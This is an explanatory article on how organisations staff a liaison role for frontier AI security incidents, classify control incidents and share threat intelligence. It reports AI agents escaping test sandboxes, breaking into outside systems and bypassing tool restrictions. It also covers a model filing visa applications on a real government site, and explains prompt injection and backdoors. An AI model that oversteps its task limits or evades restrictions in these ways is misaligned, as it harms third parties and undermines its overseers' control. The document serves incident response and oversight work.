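# The cyber-security liaison for frontier AI: reporting incidents, sharing threat intelligence and working with critical infrastructure

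## What a cyber-security liaison for frontier AI does

A cyber-security liaison for frontier AI is the person or small team through whom an organisation sends and receives urgent security information about the most capable AI systems. The organisation may be a frontier AI developer, a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI that trains the most capable general-purpose models. It may also be a government body, or a company that only uses AI or simply owns a computer that an AI system has reached. This last group includes critical infrastructure operators, which run essential services such as power, water, health care, transport and finance.

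An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so it can run commands, browse the web or send messages as well as produce text. An agent with network access can reach other people's machines, and this happened repeatedly in the summer of 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' own researchers thought it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes had occurred. If they are right, a developer will often learn of an escape only after an administrator elsewhere notices something wrong. Misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by attacking a computer network, leaves its victims in much the same position. Developers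 therefore need someone who knows whom to call, what to say while many of the facts are missing, and how soon to say it.

The liaison deals with the people responsible for an AI system, not the system itself. A hospital that finds an agent in its network needs a person at the organisation that runs the agent, with enough authority there to get the test stopped, get the developer's logs preserved and secure a commitment to repair the damage. The hospital could in principle question the agent, but the answers would be evidence of uncertain value and would not achieve any of this.

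The duties of a cyber-security liaison for frontier AI have to be gathered from separate documents, some binding and many not, and an organisation that has such a person may well use another title. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on AI incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Three of its ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, to notify government and to share information publicly, but none is to appoint a liaison. The division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and academia, lists clarifying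 it as future work.

### The vocabulary, and why American documents say "super intelligence"

US official documents from late 2026 use the term "super intelligence", or SI, where almost everyone else uses "AI". President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the older term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explained that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, that older rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

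The new American term can confuse the people a liaison works with. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, so a plant engineer who receives an American notice about an "SI incident" may dismiss it as science fiction when it concerns an ordinary commercial coding agent. Searches and mail filters need to include both "SI" and "AI" because both are in use. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), for example, has the new name but still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework".

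The joint guidance also defines an "SI control incident", here shortened to "control incident", as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and so breach limits that the operator set on the task or put in place to keep humans in charge. NSA (2026), in its press release on the guidance, gives examples such as agents that bypass restrictions to reach unauthorised systems, or that move sensitive data somewhere it should not go. The guidance defines a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

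"Cybersecurity incident", the older term, covers an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data, or that breaks security rules. NIST, NSA and CISA identify a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its data. An agent that breaks into another firm's server on its own initiative produces both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may produce only a control incident. A criminal who directs a model to break into a bank produces only a cybersecurity incident, because the model did what someone told it to. In all these cases, an affected party is any outside person or organisation whose systems, data or work the event touched.

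### Three places where the post can sit

Most of the written duties fall on the developer. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations that train or test highly capable agents to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, and to open channels through which outsiders can report them. A developer's liaison handles the parts of this work that involve outsiders. The liaison may also have to handle coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means that when a model finds a security flaw in someone else's product, the liaison tells the maker privately so that the maker can fix it before anyone publishes it.

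The developer's liaison mostly needs plain facts from an affected company: which machine the agent reached and when, whether that machine controls anything physical, and whom to call in the middle of the night. From government, the liaison needs to know which events the authorities want to hear about and through which channel, and sometimes needs help finding a system's owner when the developer's logs show only an IP address.

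In a government body, the liaison takes in reports from AI developers and critical infrastructure operators and turns them into warnings for everyone else. Developers need to report early, with enough technical detail for outsiders to act on, and operators need to be candid, because they may see an intrusion before the developer does. In return, the liaison can offer threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and their traces that helps others detect or stop them. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that a mechanism for receiving reports does not by itself provide the capacity to act on them. The brief also describes information that never reaches those who need it because nobody has the task of receiving it, which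 is a strong argument for having a liaison.

Of the three liaison roles, the one in an ordinary company or infrastructure operator is probably the least often filled. SANS, which trains security staff, publishes an online self-check of nine questions. One is whether a company's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. Another is whether a company that relies on an outside AI model to examine the evidence could switch to its own computing capacity if the provider refused the files in the middle of an incident. Few firms seem ready for any of this. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's opinion piece, writes that many organisations have well-rehearsed plans for ransomware and stolen passwords, but not many have updated them for AI incidents. That is one practitioner's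 impression and not a survey, though it is consistent with how recent the problem is.

An operator's liaison needs the developer to provide an account of what the agent did, the relevant logs, a list of any passwords it obtained, and confirmation that it has stopped. The liaison also needs government to send warnings and to vouch for the developer. An agency that both sides already know can do this, which helps because a stranger who rings a water company to say "our AI has been inside your systems, please tell us about your network" sounds like a fraudster.

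### Sharing, reporting and response

Information moves between these seats for different purposes, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that people who treat the purposes as one design bad channels. Its brief separates three activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge, usually voluntary. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority that a defined kind of event has occurred. Incident response is the work of containing an event, limiting the harm and recovering from it. The Forum compares them in this way:

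| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After the event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the event |
| Direction | Many directions | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
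| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

An invented case shows how they differ in practice. A developer is testing an agent on a security exercise. On Monday the agent tries to get through the gateway that separates the test from the internet, and fails. On Thursday night it gets through and finds a password that someone had left in public code. It uses the password to log in to the server on which a regional water company schedules its maintenance, but changes nothing there.

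The response starts that night, when the developer's engineers stop the agent, close the gateway and save the logs. Meanwhile, the liaison rings the water company, whose staff change the password and check whether the agent could have reached the pumps. The two sides exchange facts by telephone, and some turn out to be wrong. Reporting comes next. The developer and the water company each work out whether the event meets the criteria of any authority they answer to, and if it does, they send a formal notice in the form and by the deadline that authority requires. Somebody with a view of the whole industry then knows about the event, though the notice does nothing to secure the server.

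The liaison can share information at any stage, and Monday's events matter more for sharing than Thursday's. Monday's failed attempt was a near-miss that probably wouldn't have met any authority's threshold for a formal report. But another developer with the same gateway may have seen the same trick a month before and found the fix. If the liaison had described the attempt to other developers on Tuesday, the water company might have avoided Thursday's incident. Afterwards, the liaison can send the agent's method to those developers and the traces it left to other water companies.

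The Frontier Model Forum concludes from this distinction that near-misses and other early signals belong mainly in voluntary channels. It argues that broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to spot, and that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. Both effects are plausible, but the Forum's members are also the companies that a broad duty would bind. Their preferred arrangement has a drawback in the invented case, where the authority is entitled to hear about Thursday's events but hears about Monday's only if the company chooses to share them. How much that matters depends on how freely developers share information in practice.

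The distinction helps the liaison know what kind of message they are sending. A friendly email to an official "for information" may or may not count as a formal report, and it is better to settle that before sending it. Security teams separately indicate how widely the recipient may share a message, using a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). The joint US guidance, for instance, is labelled TLP:CLEAR, which allows anyone to share it without restriction.

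### The bodies a liaison meets

In the United States, the natural first contact for a developer is a small centre within NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, it was the government's primary point of contact for the AI industry. It had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had completed more than 40 pre-release model evaluations.

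The centre's position has since become less stable. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others expect it to gain influence and perhaps funding. These changes also matter to a liaison because a contact made in May may be out of date by December.

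CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian agency that receives reports of cybersecurity incidents and warns the operators of essential services. Mascellino (2026) reported on 10 November, in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, that CISA's form now has room for detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A rule that would require critical infrastructure operators to report was still waiting for White House review. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center matters most to a liaison whose organisation serves the military, since the NSA recommends the joint guidance particularly to those who protect national security systems and defence contractors.

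The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, sits above these agencies. Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes a team of four under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump's statement, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), gave it the task of coordinating the federal effort to keep the country ahead in AI. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the Force is also to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers, and Clayton may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. A liaison should follow the Force's policy decisions, but nothing in these descriptions makes it a contact for urgent calls.

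Britain divides the work between two bodies. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models and studies their risks. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute does not wish to impose requirements on developers and offers to work out good practice with them, drawing on its work with CAISSI. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, handles cybersecurity incidents of national importance, whether or not they involve AI. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, by contrast supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, and developers of the most capable ones must by law report serious incidents to it.

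Two kinds of industry body also share threat information. The Frontier Model Forum runs a voluntary exchange among its members, which in May 2026 were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides for the NIST workshop that month. A warning sent through it also doesn't reach every important developer. xAI, for example, had agreed to government testing but was not a member. Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) do similar work for firms in a single sector, such as electricity, water, health care or banking. A small water company may have no contacts at any AI developer but still belong to its sector's ISAC. If a developer's liaison needs to warn several hundred such companies by evening, the ISAC may be the only practical route.

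## Setting up the post: authority, contacts and drills

An organisation can appoint a liaison and still be unable to warn anyone. In the invented case above, suppose the developer whose agent logged in to the water company's server on Thursday night had prepared badly. At two on Friday morning, the water company's administrator notices the login, traces it to the developer's network and looks for someone to tell. The developer's website lists a security mailbox, but the only employee who reads it is on leave. The administrator tries customer support and reaches a chatbot. On Friday afternoon a support manager passes the message to an engineer, who has known about the escape since the night before but has no authority to discuss it with outsiders. The only lawyer who could approve a call is on a long flight and then off for the weekend. The water company gets its answer on Monday morning,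 after more than three days without knowing which password the agent had used.

This developer had a named person, a mailbox and an approval process, but it lacked a "posture". The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) reserves that word for functions that actually operate, as opposed to the structure on paper.

The Japanese guide is mostly conceptual. It covers how far staff can see what an AI system is doing and how precisely they can stop it, and it recommends that the chief AI officer and the chief information security officer lead the preparation. It has no staffing plan or contact register. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, is more practical. It includes a sample table of who decides what, a list of message templates to prepare and a calendar of exercises. Both guides are mainly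 for organisations whose own AI system fails or comes under attack, so a developer whose agent breaks into a stranger's server has to work out most of the arrangements for dealing with outsiders itself.

### The written mandate

The mandate is a one- or two-page document, signed by a senior executive, that states in advance what the liaison may tell outsiders. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend something similar for technical controls: a policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, such as when to cut off an agent, so that software can enforce it automatically. A company can also decide in advance when to call the people an agent has reached.

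No published guide supplies a standard text. A developer's mandate might divide information like this:

| | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose at once | That something has happened or may have happened; which of the recipient's machines the agent reached, and when; whether the agent has stopped; which passwords to change; whom to call back | The liaison on duty |
| Disclose with approval | Extracts from logs; the suspected cause; details of an unreleased model; how many others the event touched | A named executive on call, advised by a lawyer |
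| Leave to others | Names of other affected parties; classified information; statements about fault or compensation | The party or agency concerned, or the legal department |

The top row is limited almost entirely to facts about the recipient's own systems, so that the liaison will rarely have to retract anything. This suits the first hours of an incident. The forum post *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* says there may be no justification at that stage for declaring more than that something anomalous occurred. Its first priority is to preserve the evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. A liaison who offers a theory of the cause on the first night makes it more likely that this will happen too soon.

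The mandate also has to cover what happens when the approver doesn't answer. One workable rule is that the liaison tries the approver for 30 minutes, then a deputy for another 30. If neither answers, the liaison may disclose whatever the recipient needs to prevent further harm, and must record why. The exact time limits matter less than having some. Without them, the liaison stays silent by default, and the resulting harm falls on outsiders.

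A reasonable objection to this rule is that a tired employee at four in the morning may warn the wrong company or reveal something the law protects. Limiting the fallback to protective facts reduces the first risk but doesn't remove it. To address the second, a lawyer should review the list of permitted disclosures before an incident, because no internal document can override secrecy law or a duty to protect personal data. That review takes some work because, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, all 50 US states have their own breach notification laws, and the EU has separate regimes for critical infrastructure, finance and personal data.

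The liaison's mandate should also include the authority inside the company to wake engineers, have logs preserved and reach whoever can stop the agent. In the coalition's sample table, the incident commander, who runs the response, is accountable for taking a model offline, and engineers carry it out. The liaison doesn't need that power, but does need phone numbers for the incident commander and the engineers.

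### Security, legal or public policy

Three departments have a plausible claim to the post, and the choice affects how candid the notices will be.

The security department usually has people on duty at odd hours and gets the facts first. Its staff also share a technical vocabulary with the administrator at the other end. But they may have built the gateway that failed, which gives them a reason to play down the failure. They may also lack the expertise to handle an event that is not a break-in, such as an agent making unauthorised payments. In its slides on AI incidents, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes strong cyber response as an important foundation but cautions that relying on it too heavily may backfire in some incidents.

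Lawyers know the deadlines and can keep internal analysis under legal privilege, which protects confidential advice from disclosure in court. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample table, the legal department is accountable for external communications, the communications staff do the work, and the incident commander is only consulted. The coalition tells readers to adapt the table, and a developer should, because the arrangement suits a press statement better than a call to a water company at three in the morning. It leaves the decision to make that call with people who know the incident second-hand and whose professional duty is to protect their own company. Lawyers also treat every sentence as possible evidence, so drafts tend to get shorter and go out later.

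A public policy team knows the officials the liaison will have to reach. But it also argues with them about regulation, so they may hear a warning as lobbying. The team may also delay an embarrassing warning to protect the company's image. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that AI companies were preparing for a public backlash as part of their worst-case planning. Such planning is prudent, but people whose job is to limit public anger have a reason to prefer a vague notice when an affected company needs a precise one.

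For most developers, the security department is probably the best place for the liaison, provided that the mandate deals with the department's weaknesses. A lawyer on call should advise within a fixed time. The communications staff should see notices to affected parties but have no veto over them. The liaison should also be able to go directly to an executive outside the security department when that department was at fault.

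Setting up the post does not require a new department. Hengesbaugh warns large enterprises against a separate playbook for AI incidents and would reuse the existing crisis commander, communications chain and arrangements for legal privilege. He argues that AI incidents overlap with cyber, privacy and intellectual property incidents, and that a parallel process would confuse people who have already rehearsed the existing one. The argument is stronger still for a small utility, where the liaison may also run the network.

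### The contact register

The contact register lists the people the liaison may have to reach, and it should be current enough to rely on at night. Each entry needs a name, a role, at least one deputy, a time zone and the date somebody last tested the number. It should also record what the contact wants to hear about. Lucas argued in *Thoughts*, a commentary on CISA's first AI incident exercise, that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve as a whole, and that it is better to identify which data each party lacks. For example, a water company wants to know whether an agent came near its pumps, and another developer wants to know how the agent got through the gateway.

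Every number in the register should be a verified call-back number, obtained from an official site or an earlier meeting, not from the message that raised the alarm. The check has to work in both directions. When the developer's liaison calls the water company, the administrator should be able to hang up, look up the developer's published number and reach the same duty desk. This takes two minutes and stops most impostors. It fails if the published number leads to a general switchboard whose operators have never heard of the liaison.

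The liaison next needs a channel that works when the main network doesn't. Any security team needs one, because an intruder who can read the company's email can follow the response to the intrusion. At a frontier developer, the intruder may be the company's own AI agent. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to map the channels agents could use to communicate without permission. Until engineers know what an agent reached, the liaison should assume that it could have read the internal chat. A suitable backup is a set of phones and messaging accounts that don't depend on the company's login system, plus a paper copy of the register. Outside contacts must have the backup details in advance, or they may mistake a message from an unfamiliar account for fraud.

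Some exchanges with government will be classified, and a developer that wants to take part needs staff with security clearances. Because clearances can take months, the developer has to arrange them before an incident. It needs more than one cleared person in case one is unavailable. A cleared liaison may learn of a threat and be unable to tell the engineers who could fix the weakness. The liaison should therefore agree with the agency beforehand on how to request an unclassified version that contains only the protective steps.

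### An inbound channel for strangers

NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to create channels for reports of control incidents and for information from affected third parties. The Coalition for Secure AI has a narrower list of internal reports, user complaints and vendor alerts, all of which come from people who already have some relationship with the AI company. The water company's administrator has no such relationship and may not know that the intruder was an AI agent.

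A channel for such people should require little of them. It should offer a phone number and a short web form, with a promise that a person will reply within, say, an hour. The form should have fields for what the sender saw, when, on which system, and how to call back. It should not require proof that an AI was involved, because the developer can check its own logs for that. A bug bounty form, which companies use to pay outsiders for finding flaws, is a poor substitute if the sender must accept confidentiality terms before describing what happened.

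Reports will also arrive through unplanned channels. The Coalition for Secure AI retells a case from a footnote in Anthropic's April 2026 documentation for Mythos Preview, in which a researcher learned that the model under test had escaped its container from an unexpected email he received while in a park. Support staff, sales staff and researchers need a one-line instruction on where to forward such messages, and a support chatbot needs a rule for passing them to a person.

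Employees may be the hardest group to get reports from, because they may have to report a colleague's mistake. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) cites aviation, where staff can report confidentially and without their names, and argues that a de-identified channel would encourage engineers and whistleblowers to describe failures in detail. The proposal concerns incident reporting in general, but the reasoning also applies to a single company. However, the liaison can't easily ask an anonymous sender a follow-up question, and more of the reports will be mistaken or malicious. An anonymous report is therefore enough reason to check the logs at once, but a weak basis for calling a water company.

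### How many people the post needs

A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 / 40 = 4.2 employees. If a fifth of working time goes to leave and training, each employee covers only 32 hours, and the number rises to 168 / 32 = 5.25. That still leaves no second person on duty to call the next victim.

Few organisations can justify this. At an assumed $150,000 per person, 5.3 people cost about $800,000 a year. In arguing for steady funding, Japan's AI Safety Institute cites a blog's summary of research by the consultancy Forrester, which put conventional incident response at 10 to 15 percent of cybersecurity budgets. At that rough rate, the liaison's seat would use up the entire incident response budget of a company that spends $5 million to $8 million a year on security.

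An on-call rota is much cheaper than a night and weekend shift. The liaison works office hours, and somebody carries a phone for the other 128 hours of the week. If the phone rings twice a month and each call takes three hours, the person on call works six hours a month. Staff on a night and weekend shift would work about 555 hours a month and spend most of them waiting.

The rota still needs more people than managers tend to expect. If people are away a fifth of the time, a team of five has four available at any moment, so each is on call for one in four of the weeks they work. If the mandate also requires a deputy on call, that rises to one in two, which few people will put up with for long. With eight people, it falls to just under one in three. They needn't all be full-time liaisons. Security engineers can take turns if they know the mandate and have used the register.

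An on-call rota sacrifices speed and some quality of judgement, because a person woken at three in the morning needs perhaps half an hour to become useful. A government body that takes in reports from a whole country should probably have someone on duty at all hours, as should a developer that runs agents with network access through the night. Many larger companies have an intermediate option, since their security operations centre already has staff at all hours who can answer the phone, write down the facts and wake the liaison.

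### What exercises and workshops have shown

CISA held its first AI incident exercise in June 2024. It was a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented event. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour session with more than 50 experts at a Microsoft site in Virginia. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) lists OpenAI, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA among the participants. CISA later ran a second exercise to test a draft playbook for collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to its page on the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

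These exercises addressed a different problem from the one developers faced in 2026. The 2024 scenario was a cyberattack on a system that used AI, and CISA defined the incidents it covered by the harm to that system and to others that depended on it. That definition barely covers an agent that leaves a developer's test and enters a water company's server. CISA published the scenario in three modules, as WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* noted at the time, and a developer can reuse it for a drill. But the developer should change it so that its own agent is the intruder and the affected party is an organization with no ties to the developer.

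The scope had widened by the NIST workshop of May 2026. The opening presentation, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), separated attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction, and proposed a workstream for each. A separate panel discussed roles and responsibilities for AI agents. When NIST published its report on the workshop, NIST IR 8621, in November, it left to future work the question of who does what among developers, deployers (the companies that put a developer's model into service) and users. A liaison setting up a post in December 2026 therefore has no official division of labour to copy. NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response and may produce new resources to help model developers prepare.

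When roles are unclear, an affected company gets several answers, none of which explains the incident. The Japanese AI Safety Institute gives the fictional example of a factory whose AI agent, misled by instructions hidden in a report, starts shipping goods in the middle of the night. The developer says the model is normal, and the agent's provider says the command was unexpected. Neither has the records to show what happened, so the investigation stalls. The institute recommends better logging along the whole chain of suppliers.

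The Coalition for Secure AI tries to divide the work in advance. Developers and other providers are responsible for the soundness of the model and the infrastructure it runs on, while the companies that use it are responsible for their prompts, their own filters and detecting incidents. The coalition wants contracts to set out this division, and Hengesbaugh also recommends including incident response in agreements with vendors. The most useful clauses for a liaison are those that specify who calls whom, how fast, and who keeps which logs. These clauses don't cover the water company in the invented case, because it is neither a provider nor a user and has no contract with the developer. It depends entirely on the developer's mandate and inbound channel.

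Only a drill can establish whether those work. West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight* that checklists and response plans are not enough for government agencies, which need realistic exercises to find their blind spots before an attack exposes them. The coalition suggests a tabletop exercise every quarter, plus larger simulations to test communication channels and practise notifying regulators. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise want drills to cover reporting as well as the technical response.

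A useful drill for the liaison's post is small and slightly unfair. On a Sunday night, a colleague whom the duty staff don't know poses as the administrator of a small utility and sends a report through the public form. The organisers have told the approver not to answer the phone, and they tell staff to treat the company's email as compromised. The report should be ambiguous, because Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that escalation criteria can miss the incidents they exist to catch. The organisers then time three intervals: from the report to a reply by a person, from the reply to a decision on what to disclose, and from the decision to a call that reaches the right desk on a verified number. They should repeat the drill while the regular liaison is on holiday.

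## Deciding what kind of event it is and how serious

A liaison who has just taken a call from a stranger needs a working label for the event within about an hour, because the label affects whom to call next. If an agent acted on its own, the engineers who run it can usually end the problem. If a criminal was directing it, stopping that agent may only send the criminal to another company's model, and other developers need to know what to look for. Four questions are enough for a first classification:

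1. Did a person direct the action? That person could be the operator, a user, or an attacker who planted instructions where the agent would read them. If so, the event is an operator's mistake, misuse or an attack. If nobody did, it is a control incident or a near-miss.
2. Was the AI system the source of the harm or its target? If it was the source, somebody has to trace what it reached. If it was the target, because an intruder stole or altered the model, the developer has a cybersecurity incident of its own. It can be both.
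3. Did anything outside the developer change? A login, a new record or a payment counts, even if it hurt nobody. If something did change, there is an affected party to call.
4. Is it still going on, or could it start again? The answer sets the urgency and has no bearing on the class.

Engineers should be stopping the agent while the liaison works through the list. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer at this stage, especially when the question is who directed the action. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria for escalating AI incidents, partly because responders can rarely establish it so early. They cite World Health Organization rules that require countries to report certain outbreaks whether the cause is natural or deliberate. The liaison can likewise use intent to label the event but not to decide whether to act, since the water company has to change its password whoever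 was behind the login.

### The official definitions

As NIST, NSA and CISA define it, a control incident requires "significant uninstructed actions" by an agent, and many borderline cases depend on that wording. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The limits that the agent breaches can be "explicit or implicit", so a developer can't excuse a breach by saying that nobody had written the rule down. The event doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The agencies don't define "significant", which is the weak point of the definition.

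The line between a control incident and a near-miss is less clear. In the invented case of the water company, Monday's failed attempt counts as a near-miss because the gateway blocked it. But an agent that attacks the gateway breaks an implicit rule against doing so, even if the attack fails, and on that reading the attempt was also a control incident. The wording allows either reading, so a developer should choose one in its written criteria so that its incident count doesn't depend on who classifies each event.

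The older definition of a cybersecurity incident comes from a US statute. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, NIST's general guide to incident response by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, uses it too. The definition covers actual or imminent danger to information or an information system, as well as a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

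The older definition therefore puts close calls in the same class as completed events, while the new guidance separates them. Monday's attempt may have been only a near-miss in terms of control but still a full cybersecurity incident for the developer, because it threatened to violate the developer's security policy.

The overlap is also wider than the agencies' examples suggest. An unauthorised payment may well fall outside the half of the older definition that covers information systems, but the other half may apply if the payment broke a security or acceptable use policy. When both labels fit, the liaison should record both, because different people may be waiting for each.

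### Instructions planted by an attacker

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat the actions of an agent whose model someone deliberately backdoored the same way. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, distinguishes events in which someone is trying to make the system misbehave from those in which nobody told it to do what it did.

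The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. After an injection, the developer has to find the planted text, block its source and warn others whose agents may read the same page. A control incident has no attacker, so the fault lies in the model, its task or its containment.

One event can still be both an attack and a control incident. Suppose hidden text in a supplier's invoice tells an agent to forward a mailbox to an outside address. The agent does so, then deletes the log of the transfer. The forwarding is part of the attack, but the deletion is a control incident because nobody told the agent to do it. The mailbox's owner has a cybersecurity incident however the developer classifies the event.

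The exclusion also gives developers a convenient excuse, because saying an event was "probably an injection" moves it out of the class that reflects worst on the model. A sensible internal rule is to treat the event as a control incident until somebody can point to the planted instruction in the record of what the agent read. A mistake by the developer's own staff does not count as an instruction, since the agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error.

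### The visa applications, step by step

In 2026 Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, Hoefer recounts, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), this produced one incomplete nonimmigrant visa application in May and 19 more in August. The department had processed none of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them, and it said its systems had not been compromised.

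Anthropic notified US officials in early October and published its account on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour the company found into four categories: submitting sensitive forms on real websites, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. The company withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and judged that all the cases had minimal real-world effect. The White House took the cases more seriously and responded by demanding reporting, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

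The action was uninstructed. Somebody told the model to complete a form, but the researchers had set up a practice copy, obviously to keep test data away from the real one. The model crossed that implicit limit on the task, although a defender could say that it did its job in the wrong place. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an attacker was involved.

The AI system was the source of the event, but it is less clear whether the State Department's website was also the target of a cybersecurity incident. Hoefer doesn't consider the event a conventional intrusion because the model used a public form as the public does. But 20 false records in a government queue do some harm to the integrity of the information there, and automated filing may have broken the site's rules of use. The department is the right body to decide, so a liaison at the developer should not tell it that no cybersecurity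 incident took place.

Something outside the developer changed, because 20 applications existed that no applicant had made. "None were processed" is a reason for a low severity score, but an outside party was still affected.

No filing was under way when the reviewers found the applications, but the conditions that had produced them in May had produced 19 more in August and would have remained until somebody changed them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. After that, a liaison could reasonably say that the incident had ended.

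The event was a control incident, then, and possibly a minor cybersecurity incident as well. The only real doubt about the main label is whether the actions were "significant". Submitting a false application to a government probably is, even if nobody reads it, since the definition doesn't require any outside effect. Small changes to the facts would have led to other answers:

| If instead ... | The event would have been ... |
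|---|---|
| a researcher had pasted in the live address by mistake and told the model to submit the form | an operator's error, because someone instructed the action |
| hidden text on a web page had sent the model to the live form | an attack by prompt injection |
| a customer had used the model to file false applications | misuse |
| a network gateway had blocked the submission | a near-miss |
| the model had broken into other applicants' files | a control incident and clearly a cybersecurity incident |
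| officials had processed the applications | still a control incident, with a higher severity score |

### Scoring severity

NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set severity scores but provide no scale, and they leave the subject to future work. They give as example factors the actions the agent took without instructions and the degree of impact on internal or external systems.

Anthropic used a more detailed set in September, when it assessed earlier incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security exercises. It argued that the misbehaviour was limited because the models kept to the exercise they had been given, each incident involved a single copy of Claude, the copies never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence, and some tried to stop. It later rated the October cases, including the visa applications, as significantly less severe than those attacks.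 The comparison is believable, although Anthropic was assessing its own models.

All of Anthropic's factors concern the agent's behaviour. A hacked company cares more about the effect: how many systems the agent reached, whether they control anything physical, whose data they hold and whether anyone can undo the damage. It is better to score the severity of behaviour and effect separately, because a well-behaved agent can do a lot of harm by accident. A near-miss, or an agent that hides its tracks but does no harm, may deserve a high score for behaviour despite scoring close to zero for effect.

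Managers tend to prefer a single number, and the US national scheme for cybersecurity incidents is an official model for producing one. As the Cyber Policy Portal describes it, the scheme multiplies the score for each category by a weight and adds up the results. The total, between 0 and 100, corresponds to a priority level from "baseline" up to "emergency".

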